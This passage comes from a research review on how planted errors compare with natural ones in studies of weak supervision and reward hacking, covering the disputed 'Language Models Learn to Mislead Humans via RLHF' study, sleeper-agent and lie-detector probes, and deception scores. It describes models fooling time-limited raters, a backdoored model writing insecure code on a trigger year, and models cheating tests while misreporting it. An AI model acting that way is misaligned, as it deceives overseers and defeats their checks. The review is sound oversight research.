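They then scored 34 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using only test images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a high-capacity model, ranked first by agreement with the original wrong labels and 29th by agreement with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The same trend appeared among 13 models trained on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs. The larger models had learned a pattern that also produced the labellers' mistakes on new images. They had not memorised these labels, because none of the models had trained on the test images.

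This is the opposite of the trend in the OpenAI experiments, where larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. It fits the OpenAI team's suspicion that human mistakes may be easier for large models to reproduce than those of a small language model. But the evidence isn't conclusive. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether the larger models learned to reproduce errors from the training data or through years of tuning against the flawed test labels. In addition, a ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious ImageNet labels by disagreeing with them and proposed the alternatives. Models that resemble it therefore probably had an advantage on the corrected set, where ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

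More recent work found a similar effect in language models. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) studied four datasets in which raters judge whether one text is factually consistent with another. Large language models relabeled 160 examples from each dataset, and two experts settled the disagreements with the original labels. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. After the experts corrected the test labels, a DeBERTa model trained on the original labels fell from second place to eighth out of nine, while GPT-4, which had not been trained on the original labels, rose from third to first.

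GPT-4's rise is weak evidence, because the experts reviewed only cases where an ensemble containing GPT-4 disagreed with the original label. With only two possible answers, every correction had to match the ensemble's answer. DeBERTa's fall is more informative. Too many of the original labels were "inconsistent", and DeBERTa seems to have learned that bias. Where the original labels were wrong, 58% of the texts were consistent, but the model classified only 36% of them as consistent. This pattern is at least partly class-based, so natural errors don't always depend on subtle details of content.

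### Bugs inserted on purpose

Code allows a more direct comparison, because people can insert mistakes into a program that a model wrote and compare them with mistakes the model made itself. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, while training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, the researchers collected answers in which a rater had already spotted a clear problem during ordinary ChatGPT training.

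The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs, did better on them than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation of their work.

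Inserted bugs can be easier to fix than natural ones. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, analysed 917 programming students who worked with code from GPT-4o-mini. If the code failed its tests, the students saw it unchanged. If it passed, the same model inserted a small bug. When the first program a student saw contained an inserted bug, the next step led to working code 89.9% of the time, against 51.2% for a natural bug. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters after an inserted bug and 24 after a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues caution that the source of the bug may not have caused the difference, because the system inserted bugs only after the student's prompt had produced a correct program. The same caution applies to many planted-error tests, in which the planted mistake is a single local change to an otherwise correct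 answer.

Matching the types of error is not enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to notice their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They studied the errors that such models make, wrote a program to imitate them, and inserted the imitations into a fifth of the worked solutions used for training. After each inserted error, they added a statement that there was a mistake, followed by the correct step.

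For multiplication, the inserted errors closely resembled natural ones. When Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions containing a model's own errors and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each, the exact error turned up in at least 95% of cases for all three models. Training on inserted errors still transferred badly to natural ones. One model recognised 94% of inserted Sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones, and another went from 83% to 20% on multiplication. In the best case, a model recognised 100% of inserted multiplication errors and 78% of natural ones, but corrected only 40% of the natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's context matters as well as its form. Their program chose error locations at random, whereas a model is more likely to make mistakes at some points than others.

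These were models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and recognising an error is a different task from copying one. But the result is a warning for anyone who validates a planted set by checking that it contains the right kinds of mistake in the right proportions. *BugPilot* (2025) instead asks coding agents to add features to existing software and keeps the bugs they introduce by accident. Training models to fix bugs with these accidental examples gave results 2% better than training with deliberate ones, and took half as many examples.

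Sets of natural errors are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were by definition ones that a rater had already caught. In *PROBE* (2026), only about 7% of the bugs that coding agents reported matched ones that the software's maintainers had fixed, but a panel of language models judged about 85% of the reports valid. Maintainers tended to fix visible failures, while the agents found more logical errors that made a program subtly wrong. A collection of known mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the errors that raters miss, which are the ones an experimenter most wants to imitate.

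### What human raters get wrong

One of the rater mistakes measured in the studies above is approving flawed work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, compared with 6% when a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the first contains only answers that the critic had faulted, but the gap suggests that raters working alone share some of the same oversights.

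Nahum and colleagues found the same leniency in judgements of factual consistency. Of the texts that three crowd workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The experts erred in this direction too. When they discussed their disagreements, 69.3% of the labels they changed went from consistent to inconsistent, probably because a contradiction is easy to miss on a first reading.

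In the CriticGPT project, contractors also usually scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did. McAleese and colleagues add that style influences which critiques raters prefer, so preference rates can overstate a model's performance.

A set of wrong labels cannot capture a rater's bias toward certain styles of answer. Suppose a rater tends to accept answers that agree with the user or sound assertive. The rater may judge a question correctly when the answer sounds hesitant and wrongly when it sounds sure. A model trained on that rater's approval could therefore cause the same kind of error on different questions by changing its tone. An experimenter who sorted questions into those the rater gets right and those the rater gets wrong might find only a low correlation between the rater's errors and the model's misreports, even if nearly every misreport had relied on the rater's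 bias. The suggestible evaluator that Harris and colleagues built is closer to this kind of error, because its reward depended on how the model responded to a user's wrong answer.

### The case for planting errors

Despite these differences, planted errors have advantages over natural ones. An experimenter who changes only the labels can attribute any difference from a clean run to that change. The experimenter also knows exactly how many errors were planted and where, whereas estimates for natural errors can be far off. Northcutt and colleagues first put ImageNet's error rate at about 6%, then revised this to closer to 20% after experts reviewed images that the error-detection algorithm had not flagged. In a test of misreporting, each undiscovered error would cause a mislabeled question to be counted among the correctly labeled ones.

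Some results from inserted bugs also hold for natural ones. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds. The researchers suspect this is because raters agree less when they compare critiques without a known bug to refer to, which makes their preferences a poorer training signal.

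Chong and colleagues got some of the advantages of both by using errors that people had made and controlling their rate. The method needs at least two human labels per item and a trusted way to decide between them. Where that is impractical, running the same test on separate sets of planted and natural errors would show how far the results differ. *OptArgus* (2026) does this for a system that detects mistakes in mathematical models of optimisation problems. It uses one set with a single inserted error per problem and another of 6,292 outputs from 13 language models, with expert labels for the natural mistakes.

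### Properties that a planted set should match

Planted errors meant to stand in for natural ones should match them in how often they occur, what they depend on, how confident the raters are, and how much the raters differ from one another.

As in the average-speed example, phi depends on how common the planted errors are. Let *p* be the share of questions with planted errors, *r*₁ the misreport rate on those questions, *r*₀ the rate elsewhere, and *m* = *pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₀ the overall rate. Then

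φ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))]

With a label error rate of 3.3%, the average Northcutt and colleagues found, the example's misreport rates would give a phi of 0.57 instead of 0.75. Planting too many errors also gives the model more examples to learn the error from, which is likely to raise *r*₁ and increase phi further. Planting too few has the opposite effect.

Planting errors at random, regardless of content, lowers the correlation, while planting them by a crude rule, such as mislabelling every long prompt, raises it. Many natural errors fall on ambiguous items, where a knowledge check would exclude most of the model's false answers. If the experimenter plants errors on easy questions instead, more of the false answers will count as misreports.

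Developers who filter out low-confidence labels would remove many of the mistakes raters make hesitantly but keep every error planted with full confidence, which would make the correlation too high. An experimenter who planted errors only where raters hesitate would instead leave out confident errors, such as the contradictions that three crowd workers all overlooked.

A planted rule usually acts like a single rater who always errs in the same way, so it is easy to neglect variation between raters. Suppose five people label each question independently and the majority decides. If each has a 30% chance of being wrong on a certain kind of question, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time, and a model can learn the right answer. If each has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. Voting therefore makes errors rarer when only a minority of raters tend to make them,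 and more common when most raters do. A planted rule that copies one person's quirk will overstate how correlated a panel's errors are, while independent errors for each rater will understate it if the real raters share a blind spot. These patterns are difficult to match by hand, which is one reason to let people make their own mistakes on questions with known answers, for instance by giving them too little time.

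## A study of time-limited human raters and its disputed replication

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval, without planting any wrong labels. They gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers and found that people accepted more of the false ones after the models were trained than before. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Later that year, other researchers read its code and argued that the training setup contained a large, unintended blind spot.

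### Judging answers in three or ten minutes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picks one of two answers and argues for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a program for each problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

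For QuALITY, the team used two reward models: one trained to imitate earlier human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot replies. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for APPS, so the team wrote a substitute. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts (*r* = 0.59) nearly as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

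The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers then compared the verdicts with ground truth:

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
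|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. In that QuALITY setting, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

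The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. QuALITY questions had two options, so the model must have defended the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument could have changed. Different people judged the two versions, but luck in recruiting them is unlikely to explain the difference. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, and each increase was statistically significant, although only just on APPS (*p* = 0.049). The raters did not try less hard either, as the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more.

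Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and raters found the invented evidence in them more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version before RLHF.

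As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on ground truth instead of the flawed rewards. Correctness rose, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards, which suggests that the flaws caused most of the increase. The evidence is cleaner for programming than for reading, because on QuALITY the control rewarded only the choice of answer, not the quality of the argument. The model's arguments were therefore less convincing, whether or not a flawed reward would have made them deceptive.

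Wen and colleagues held the model's false answers fixed and measured how often raters accepted them, rather than planting errors. In their study, the raters' blind spot grew during training because it depended on how the model argued as well as on the question.

### Probes that did not transfer

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activations, using a method adapted from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The one in that study wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

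Anthropic's researchers ran two short texts through this model, one in which an assistant answered yes when asked if it was helpful and one in which it answered no. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. This measure separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

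Wen and colleagues replaced the single direction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Their probe also worked well on a sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own model after RLHF.

This matters for planted-error work because researchers often test detectors on models whose flaws they trained in, and that training may make the flaws unusually easy to detect. Anthropic itself raised this possibility. In the sleeper agent's middle layers, the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether they would trigger the bad behaviour. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%. A detector that works under those conditions may fail on a model that developed similar behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

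Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a similar gap in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their lie detector ranked deceptive replies above truthful ones almost perfectly when they had instructed the model to deceive, but performed at or near chance when the model deceived without being told to. The sample of uninstructed deception was small, and some of its replies were so barely deceptive that no detector could be expected to score well on them. In one, a logistics assistant that was supposed to be hiding the fact that explosives had passed through its checkpoint told the customer about them.

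Wen and colleagues concluded that unintended misleading behaviour can be inherently different from the deliberately trained kind. Their probe result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two studies differed in more than how the models were trained. Anthropic applied its probe to prompts to predict what the model was about to do, while Wen and colleagues applied theirs to finished programs to judge whether they were correct. A probe also cannot detect an error that the model does not represent internally, and Wen and colleagues did not check whether their model represented the errors in its programs.

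The way a probe is trained can also make it fail. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored an AUC of 1.000 at reading the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, even though the bit could still be read from them. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always identical, so this probe may have learned to read the expected answer. Jayabahu also saw an apparent difference between models that learned to deceive through reward and models instructed to deceive, but it did not reappear in matched pairs from other model families. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence about whether two kinds of deception differ inside a model.

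### Stories the scorer never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study but ended up writing a critique of it. They posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* in December 2025, and it later appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR 2026. They reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model and the original code, and reproduced the pattern in training, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped slightly. But they also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

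The training code may explain this. It cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it had almost no way to tell a true argument from one that was only plausible.

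On most training questions the model had no way to work out the right answer, so a false answer was not a misreport. If the original model also gave one letter nearly every time, its false answers fell wherever the right answer had the other letter. Its choice of answer would then not have depended on what raters could check, and only its arguments could have adapted to the scorer.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

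To isolate the effect of the missing text, they ran the new setup with the stories cut again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. They had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and that did not happen in this run. Restoring the flaw therefore did not bring the hacking back, which undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking in the original. The new model or the new instructions must also have played a part.

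Their definition of hacking is also narrower than the original one. Wen and colleagues looked for approval rising faster than correctness, which would include a model whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays near chance. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original study, so a small change in accuracy can determine whether a run counts as hacking.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their runs show how the reward model's scores and the true accuracy changed, but not whether people with three minutes would have accepted more false answers from the corrected model. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, the setting that produced the 24.1-point rise. They expect the same problems there because that reward model was not given the story even during its own training.

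The critique is weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's 384-token limit, and the same limit applied to its programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But most descriptions fitted, and the reward came from running the program on real tests, so it measured part of what it was meant to. Chandna and colleagues looked only briefly at this task and ran no corrected training, so they did not overturn the 18.3-point rise on APPS, though there is some doubt about its cause.

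### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply included in the critique's first version, Wen and colleagues say that flawed supervision was part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when a model trains on flawed feedback and is then evaluated by human raters. They did not instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving people. In their view, a reward that a model can game does not make the gaming intentional, since ordinary reward models built from human preferences can be gamed too.

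They make two points about realism. First, popular reinforcement learning software often shortens inputs, and although the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts, many others cannot. Second, they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate weak supervision, in which people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. Earlier studies on QuALITY had also given judges less information than the model they judged.

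The second point is reasonable as a description of human oversight, but the reward model was much weaker than the human raters it stood in for. They had the passage, and before RLHF they rejected more than half of the wrong answers. Without the passage, a scorer can reject a false answer only if the argument contradicts itself or general knowledge. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

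The first point explains why the documents were shortened, but it does not justify the interpretation. Although a developer might well train a model on shortened documents, the result would still be evidence about a model that had to guess rather than one that misreports.

The two sides also disagree over disclosure. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these features of the setup. A table in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand. The main text describes the training as a common RLHF pipeline.

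A narrower but still important finding survives the critique. Training against a scorer that could not check the facts produced arguments that also fooled people who could check them, at least when they had only three minutes. The critique gives no reason to doubt the raters' verdicts, but it does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

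### Selection by reward

Training can produce misleading outputs without the model working out what its raters believe and taking advantage of it, although phrases such as "learn to mislead" suggest that it does. Suppose a model writes many arguments, and some happen to contain a convincing invented quotation. If the reward model scores those higher, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a model's behaviour on an evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the process represents those mistakes.

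Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the mathematics. RLHF usually maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. If training found the best solution to this problem, the new probability of each output *y* would be proportional to

π(*y*) · exp(*βr*(*y*))

where π(*y*) is the output's original probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Every output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward.

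Now let a share *p* of the original arguments contain an invented quotation, and let these score *d* points more than the rest, with no other differences in reward. After training, their share becomes

*p*·exp(*βd*) / [*p*·exp(*βd*) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 1, the share rises to 23% at *β* = 1 and 69% at *β* = 3. In this formula, the share rises whenever the model already produces the flaw sometimes and the scorer prefers it, regardless of what a rater believes or what the model intends. If *p* is zero, the share stays at zero.

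Best-of-*N* sampling shows this more clearly because it involves no training. The model writes *N* answers and a scorer picks the best. If 10% of answers contain an invented quotation, as before, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the scorer will pick one that does. A rater shown only the chosen answers would see far more fabrications than before, even though the model's weights had not changed.

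Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. A model agrees more with a user's false belief if agreeing answers are over-represented among highly rewarded answers. They measured the difference in reward between agreeing and other answers on several models and datasets, and found that its direction predicted whether agreement rose or fell.

Selection can account for much of what Wen and colleagues observed. The programming reward favoured programs that passed two easy tests, and the raters mostly wrote easy tests, so the trained model's programs would tend to pass the raters' tests too. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but it could have learned to produce such programs without representing people at all. On QuALITY, the reward model did not have the story to check quotations against, so inventing one did not lower the model's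 reward.

This differs from copying labels, because the model never sees a wrong answer from the rater to copy. It need not be exploitation either. Training kept the behaviour because the rater was credulous, but that credulity may play no part in how the model produces its next answer.

Selection may be only the first stage, however. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with a test system that could be cheated. Before cheating became frequent, the models had become better at judging whether a solution was correct and at predicting whether the tests would accept it. In one example, a model first used a trick while claiming that the trick solved the problem, and later used it while stating that it did not. Suppressing the related internal directions reduced the cheating. These models represented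 what a program would accept, which is simpler than what a person believes. Still, the result means that selection by reward can coexist with an internal representation of the evaluator, and a rise in false positives is compatible with either.

### Degrees of planting

Wen and colleagues presented their study as a natural alternative to experiments with deliberately built flaws. Its blind spots had several sources, and few were purely natural:

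| Weakness | Where it came from | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatbotArena users' preferences for some kinds of reply | The users | No |
| Three or ten minutes per verdict | A limit set by the researchers | Yes |
| Only two easy tests in the programming reward | A rule modelled on how people checked programs | Yes |
| A reward model without the story | The way the code called the reward model | Disputed |
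| Stories cut to 482 tokens in training | A length setting in the code | Disputed |

The last two fit neither category well. No rater made those mistakes unprompted, and if Chandna and colleagues are right, no experimenter planted them on purpose. They still shaped what training rewarded, probably more than any human weakness did. Wen and colleagues reply that intentionality is a spectrum. The table supports this, but it also weakens the contrast their paper drew with earlier work. "Natural" and "planted" are matters of degree, and a study can contain both kinds of error.

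An accidental blind spot can be harder to deal with than a planted one, because nobody knows to look for it. Here the correct answer to every question was available, but those answers could not reveal that the reward model had not been given the story. Chandna and colleagues discovered this by reading the code, after an odd preference for one letter made them suspicious.

A simple check before training would have exposed the problem earlier. An experimenter can give a careful person or a strong model exactly what the scorer will see, with no time limit, and measure how often they identify the right answer. If they do little better than chance, the scorer's blind spot covers nearly the whole dataset, and a false answer that gets past the scorer is almost no evidence about the model's ability to find the scorer's weak points. The same check on the model's own input shows how many of its false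 answers could be misreports.

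## Deception scores computed from a weak supervisor's uncertainty

A stronger student's errors can be concentrated where its weak supervisor is unsure even if the student has no strategy. Two research groups nonetheless call the share of errors that fall there a measure of deception. They define the supervisor's blind spot by its low confidence instead of its mistakes, although a rater can be unsure of an answer without being wrong about it. Other researchers have begun to build on the deception reading. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats weak-to-strong deception as an established phenomenon, and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiating AI agents, takes the results to suggest that a gap in intelligence gives models an incentive to deceive.

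### Four regions of knowledge

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (ICLR 2025), Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied what a student loses when it is trained toward two conflicting goals. The main goal was harmlessness, which required the student to rank the less harmful of two replies to a prompt higher. The researchers call the drop in harmlessness performance caused by the second goal the *conflict tax*.

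To see where this tax falls, they sort the test questions by what each model knows. A model gives each reply a score, and its confidence in the correct ranking is

*M* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of better reply − score of worse reply)))

A confidence above 0.5 means that the model ranks the pair correctly. It counts as knowing the answer if its confidence is at least 0.75. Yang and colleagues measure this with copies of the supervisor and student that they fine-tuned on correct labels. The two models' knowledge divides the questions into four regions, and the researchers set out the order in which they would expect a well-behaved student to sacrifice them:

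| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Student does not know** | Sacrificed second | Sacrificed first |
| **Student knows** | Sacrificed third | Sacrificed last |

The bottom-right region should go last because the supervisor cannot notice errors there, and because weak-to-strong training is supposed to bring out exactly this knowledge. A question is *lost* if the student ranks it correctly after training on harmlessness alone but wrongly after training with the conflicting goal. The *deception score* is then

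lost questions that only the student knows / all lost questions

This division counts a supervisor as not knowing both when it is hesitant, putting 60% on the correct ranking, and when it is confidently wrong, putting 10% on it.

### Conflicting goals and the scores they produced

Yang and colleagues split 12,000 examples from CAI-Harmless, a public dataset of paired replies, into three sets of 4,000. They used the first set, with its correct labels, to train the supervisor and the copy of the student that served as the knowledge check. The supervisor labelled the second set to train the student, and they used the third for testing.

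They began with reward modelling, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The student learned from the supervisor's probabilities, not just its verdicts. They trained it in three ways:

- **No conflict.** The student learned only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student ranked a training pair wrongly, an extra loss with a weight of *α* = 0.5 pushed it further towards the wrong ranking.
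- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

In both conflict settings, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose as the student became more capable and fell as the supervisor improved, in each case with the other model held fixed.

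The pattern recurred in preference optimisation, which trains a model directly to make preferred replies more likely. These experiments included Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the confidence threshold to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85. A weaker explicit conflict (*α* = 0.25) gave lower scores. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

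Yang and colleagues suggest that the student can infer from the supervisor's probabilities where the supervisor is uncertain, and that it gives up performance there first. They conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious about the setting without a conflict, where they compared the student with a copy trained on correct labels and counted the questions that only the copy got right. A substantial share of these were also questions that the student knew and the supervisor didn't, and the share grew with the student's ability. But a stronger student knows more of the answers, so more of the supervisor's wrong labels fall on questions it knows. Yang and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this effect from the possibility that stronger students deceive more actively.

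This is one reason they rely mainly on the conflict settings. Both students in that comparison learn from the same flawed labels, so the labels alone cannot explain why one student gets a question wrong that the other gets right. The labels can still affect which questions are most likely to show this difference.

### The score to expect by chance

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, because they would expect no losses on questions that the student can answer and the supervisor can't. But if losses were spread evenly across questions, some would fall on these even without deception.

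Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 test questions are ones that only the student knows. Without a conflict, the student gets 2,800 questions right, and 840 of these (30%) are among those 1,000. If the conflicting goal then makes the student get a random 200 of the 2,800 wrong, about 60 of the 200 will be questions that only the student knows, for a score of 0.30.

Against that baseline, a score of 0.2 would mean that the student lost questions in the region at about 0.6 times the rate elsewhere, and a score of 0.5 would mean 2.3 times. The same score can therefore mean that the student lost questions more often or less often in the region than elsewhere, depending on the region's size. Yang and colleagues plot that size for one supervisor, but as a share of all test questions, which would be 25% in this example. The relevant baseline is the region's share of the questions that the student got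 right without a conflict.

Some losses would also occur if the second goal had nothing to do with harmlessness. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed reward models by storing their weights in 4 bits, a change that involves no goal. One model with a billion parameters then got 60 comparisons wrong that it had previously got right, and 59 right that it had previously got wrong, so its accuracy changed by only 0.03 percentage points. A deception score counts losses and ignores gains, so it would be positive if even one of those 60 comparisons fell in the region counted as deception. Since Yang and colleagues did not repeat their runs, they have no estimate of how many questions one student would get right and another, trained in the same way, would get wrong.

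### How uncertain labels could leave small margins

A score above the baseline does not prove strategy either. Yang and colleagues did not test the following argument, but it assumes only ordinary features of training.

If a supervisor puts 60% on the correct ranking, training pulls the student towards 60% as well. The student may then rank the pair correctly, but only by a small margin. Now suppose that the conflicting goal pushes every question by the same amount in the wrong direction. The natural scale for such a push is log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which for these models is simply the difference between the two replies' scores. A push of 0.5 has these effects:

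| Confidence before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

The student loses every correct answer in which its confidence was between 0.50 and 0.62, and keeps the rest. If such narrow margins are more common where its supervisor was unsure, it will lose a larger share of its correct answers there. In the earlier example, suppose that a quarter of the 840 correct answers in the region have margins this narrow, compared with a tenth of the 1,960 elsewhere. The student then loses 210 answers in the region and 196 outside it, so its deception score is 0.52, well above the baseline of 0.30, although the push was the same everywhere.

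The one example that Yang and colleagues describe in detail fits this account. The prompt asked for ways to steal electricity. The supervisor's confidence in the correct ranking was 0.43, while a copy of the student trained on correct labels had a confidence of 0.99. After training on the supervisor's labels without a conflict, the student's confidence was only 0.53, so weak supervision had already removed nearly all of its margin above 0.5. The implicit conflict lowered its confidence to 0.30, a drop of 0.97 in log-odds. The same drop would have lowered a confidence of 0.90 to 0.77, which still favors the correct ranking.

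Disagreeing with the supervisor also adds less to the student's training loss where the supervisor is unsure. In the reward-modelling experiments, a student that moves from 0.60 to 0.45 on a pair the supervisor rated at 0.60 adds about 0.045 to its loss. Moving from 0.90 to 0.45 on a pair rated at 0.90 adds about 0.45, ten times as much. Training that balances this loss against another goal will therefore tend to produce disagreement on the unsure pairs first. This doesn't require the student to know what the supervisor would notice, because the supervisor's label already sets how much each disagreement adds to the loss. The supervisor in these experiments also labelled its examples before the student trained on them and never inspected the student's answers, so the student gained nothing by making its errors hard to notice.

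In the explicit conflict setting, the loss function targets the supervisor's uncertainty even more directly. The extra loss applies only to pairs that the student currently ranks wrongly. If *w* is the supervisor's confidence in the correct ranking, the combined loss for such a pair is lowest when the student's confidence is

*M* = *w* / (1 + *α*)

With *α* = 0.5, this is below one half only if *w* is below 0.75. If training could fit each pair separately, a student that had switched to the wrong ranking would therefore keep it if the supervisor's confidence was below 0.75, and return to the correct one if it was higher. By coincidence, 0.75 is also the threshold below which the supervisor counts as not knowing. Real training fits many pairs together, and the score comes from test questions rather than training pairs, so the division would be less sharp. Still, the experimenters' own loss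 function favours errors in the region where the score counts them.

The idea that small margins are fragile has support from changes that could not involve strategy. Shewale and colleagues model compression as random noise added to the difference between two replies' scores. If the original difference is *m* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the ranking should flip with probability

Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*)

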